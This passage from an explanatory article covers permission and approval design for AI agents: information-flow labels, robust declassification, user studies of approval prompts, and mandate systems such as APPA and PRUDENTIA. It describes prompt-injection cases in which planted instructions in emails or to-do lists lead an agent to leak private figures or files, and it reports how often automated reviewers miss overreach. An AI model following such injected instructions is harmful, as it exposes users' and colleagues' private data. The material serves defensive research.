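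The group with rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but its rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points below that of the group that was asked to approve each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133.

Yan's study shows that a design can cut prompts by 40% and still protect people less. It doesn't show that fewer prompts made people less careful, because the designs it compared differed in several ways. An agent with information-flow control also cuts prompts, and by Kolluri and colleagues' measures this would be an improvement regardless of what users then approved.

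The share of bad requests that people catch varies a lot between studies. Anthropic's testers refused 14% of dangerous commands, while participants in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt. Half the requests in that study were unsafe, but Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session. The studies differ in other ways too, but if rarity explains part of the gap, people would do even worse in ordinary use, where attacks are much less common.

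Some users may be watching the agent in other ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on perceived risk, trust in the agent, available time and fatigue. Interrupting works for a long coding task that the user can undo, but it doesn't help once the agent has emailed the sales figures to Marco.

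### When the user's request counts as the release

Agents can avoid some prompts by treating the user's request as permission to release data, as long as the release is robust. *APPA* cites a 2001 paper by Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers, *Robust declassification*, for the principle. Let t be the trusted text that the planner has read and u the text that an attacker controls. The decision to release, D, is robust if

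D(t, u) = D(t, u′) for every u and u′

so the attacker's choice of text makes no difference to whether the release happens.

Microsoft's sample policy for chat channels applies this principle. It compares the channel's members with the content's permitted readers only if the context is untrusted. If Alex asks the agent to post Priya's figures to a channel that includes Marco, and the planner has read nothing untrusted, the agent posts them without asking him to confirm. This seems reasonable because Alex has already named both the data and the destination.

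The rule is less convincing when the request is vague, for example when Alex asks the agent to deal with his unanswered messages and says nothing about sales figures. If both emails count as trusted, sending Marco the figures is a robust release because no attacker caused it, but Alex may not have wanted them sent.

Software has trouble telling whether a request covers a particular action. Claude Code's automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to have the project's history overwritten. Microsoft's policy accepts any request in a trusted context without attempting this judgement.

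The policy also checks only the integrity of the context, not the message's. Suppose Alex asks the agent to post a summary of several emails to a channel, and the quarantined model writes the summary without the planner reading the emails. A stranger who sent one of those emails could have included an instruction to list every figure the model can find. The stranger can't choose the channel or cause the message to be sent, but can influence which private details it contains. A stricter policy could require the content to be trusted as well, but the agent would then have to ask before posting a summary of any stranger's email.

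Endorsement widens this gap. Once the user endorses an email in PRUDENTIA, the context stays trusted after the planner reads it, and a trusted context is enough to send data to anyone. If the endorsed to-do list included "send the customer file to this address", the agent would send it without checking whether the recipient is allowed to read it. The user would have given the list's author the power to release private data while thinking they were only vouching for tasks. The endorsement prompt should probably include a warning about this, or the policy could require a reader check for any call that depends on endorsed text.

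### Who may release Priya's figures?

Robustness concerns who can trigger a release, but it doesn't determine who has the right to allow it. Alex is allowed to read Priya's figures, but he might not have the right to give them to Marco. Microsoft's prototype still sends the prompt to Alex because he is using the agent.

There is a practical case for letting Alex decide. He could forward Priya's email without the agent, and an ordinary mail system would not stop him. If the agent refused, he would probably send it himself. He also knows what he asked for and may know about Priya's phone call.

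But someone who can send something may not have permission to send it. Alex knows what he is sending when he forwards an email himself, but he may not notice the figures in one of an agent's twenty replies when he approves it. His approval shows that he didn't object, and the company may need to know whether Priya agreed.

Priya has a better claim to decide, and in Myers and Liskov's model only someone acting for her could relax her policy. But the agent has to wait for her answer, and she may be on holiday. If every colleague's agent sent her such requests, she would soon get as many prompts as Alex and know less about what each task was for.

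An administrator can't judge individual messages but can set limits that apply to everyone, such as a ban on sharing sales figures before the company publishes them. In Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, an organisation can add rules for actions that the reviewer must never approve, even when a user asks for them. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to run an action in the built-in data-theft category has to leave automatic mode or run the command by hand. Such rules prevent accidents more reliably than they stop a determined employee.

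*APPA* lets an organisation divide this authority. For each authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or a model, someone registers a mandate that limits what it may allow. A mandate can restrict the recipients, for example, or the lowest level of trust that the authority may accept. The software can also require several authorities to agree. For the sales figures, a company might use these mandates:

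- Alex may release documents that he owns to anyone in the company.
- Priya may release the sales figures to named colleagues.
- The finance director must also agree if a recipient is outside the company.

The agent would then ask Priya rather than Alex to decide about Marco. In *APPA*'s example, a support agent needs a manager's approval to refund a customer, whatever the person using the agent says. *APPA* also treats the agent's answer to its user as a release, which may go only to permitted readers, and the answer channel can't authorise its own exceptions. If the agent had access to a file that Alex may not read, Alex couldn't approve showing it to himself.

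Someone has to write the mandates, and a company that doesn't know who owns a document can't say who may release it. Who should endorse an input can depend on what the agent will do. Alex can reasonably vouch for an email if the agent will only change his own calendar, but if the agent will merge code that other people use, the project's maintainers have a stronger claim to decide.

### Prompts that show where data came from

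A good prompt would show the person the facts that made the check fail. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the data's origin, which are harder for an attacker to forge than the agent's explanation. Microsoft's message policy already names the new readers, although the sample code identifies them by account ID, which would mean little to Alex. Microsoft Agent Framework's prompt gives the tool's name and the label that caused the block. Microsoft describes these approvals as coarse and plans to explain more clearly why the user is being asked.

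Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt of this kind on people. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

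Their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact call and states its combined effect in one sentence, with links to the earlier steps that support it. It relies on software that records each file's sources independently of the agent. If the agent writes a file z from inputs x₁ to xₙ, the file keeps the history of all of them:

history(z) ⊇ history(x₁) ∪ … ∪ history(xₙ)

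This is the same cautious approach that information-flow control takes to labels, but here a person reads the result.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four prompts for 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
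| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and a log in time order added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts better seemed to reduce unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. So the experiment doesn't settle whether the new layout is better than a plain log. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each format.

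Even with the best prompt, nearly a quarter of unsafe requests got through, in sessions of about 20 minutes with people who had just started. The prompt also depends on the recording software, which detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. A reviewer would have little chance of catching a violation that the software missed. The study tested one kind of provenance prompt, so it doesn't show how people would respond to Microsoft's list of new readers or to a request for endorsement.

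More informative prompts take longer to read, but an agent that asks less often can make up for this. Basic's 48.2 interventions with o3-mini would take about 13 minutes at 16.3 seconds each. PRUDENTIA's 16.4 would take about nine minutes, even at the 33.2 seconds people needed with the most informative prompt. These figures combine two unrelated experiments and are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a company could use some of the time it saves to make more careful decisions.

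### Narrower permissions and fewer prompts

*APPA* limits what a mistaken approval can do. An authority's approval applies only to one exact call, with its particular recipient and content, and expires when that call runs. If Alex approves a reply to Marco and the agent then changes a sentence, the agent has to ask again. The approval doesn't change any label, so it can't make a later message easier to send. The main agent and a branch can't use each other's approvals.

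This protects against an agent that shows the user one message and sends another. It doesn't reduce the number of decisions, though, since the ten-item to-do list would still need ten approvals if every call failed its check. *APPA* reports benchmark results from automated runs and leaves approval fatigue to future work.

PRUDENTIA instead reduces the number of prompts, by planning around the policies and asking for broader permission. Planning adds little security risk, because the label check still applies to every call, however badly the planner predicts it. Endorsement does add risk, because a mistake affects everything that follows. Kolluri and colleagues measured how many interventions the two save together, but tested neither on people.

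A middle option would be to endorse an email for a limited purpose. A separate model could read the to-do list and propose the ten calls in a fixed format, and the user could approve them as a batch. The software would bind the approval to those ten calls, as *APPA* does for a single call. The user would make one decision but would see the outside address in the tenth item as an argument of a specific call. Nobody appears to have tested whether people read a list of ten calls more carefully than ten separate prompts. This approach would work only if the agent could specify all the calls before running the first.

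Organisations can remove some prompts before users see them. Microsoft Agent Framework has a dry-run mode that logs the calls its checks would have blocked, and developers can use this log to estimate how many prompts users would face. If one mislabelled tool causes most of them, a developer can correct its label instead of asking users to keep approving its calls. A dry run can't show how people would respond to the remaining prompts, and Microsoft reports no user study of this.

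By default, Agent Framework blocks the call and returns an error unless the developer turns approvals on. Microsoft recommends blocking for production systems in low-trust environments and approval prompts for interactive use, development and testing. Blocking makes sense for an agent that works overnight, when nobody is available to answer a prompt. It also removes the risk of a careless approval. But Marco's reply would have to wait until Alex wrote it himself, even if Priya had already agreed.
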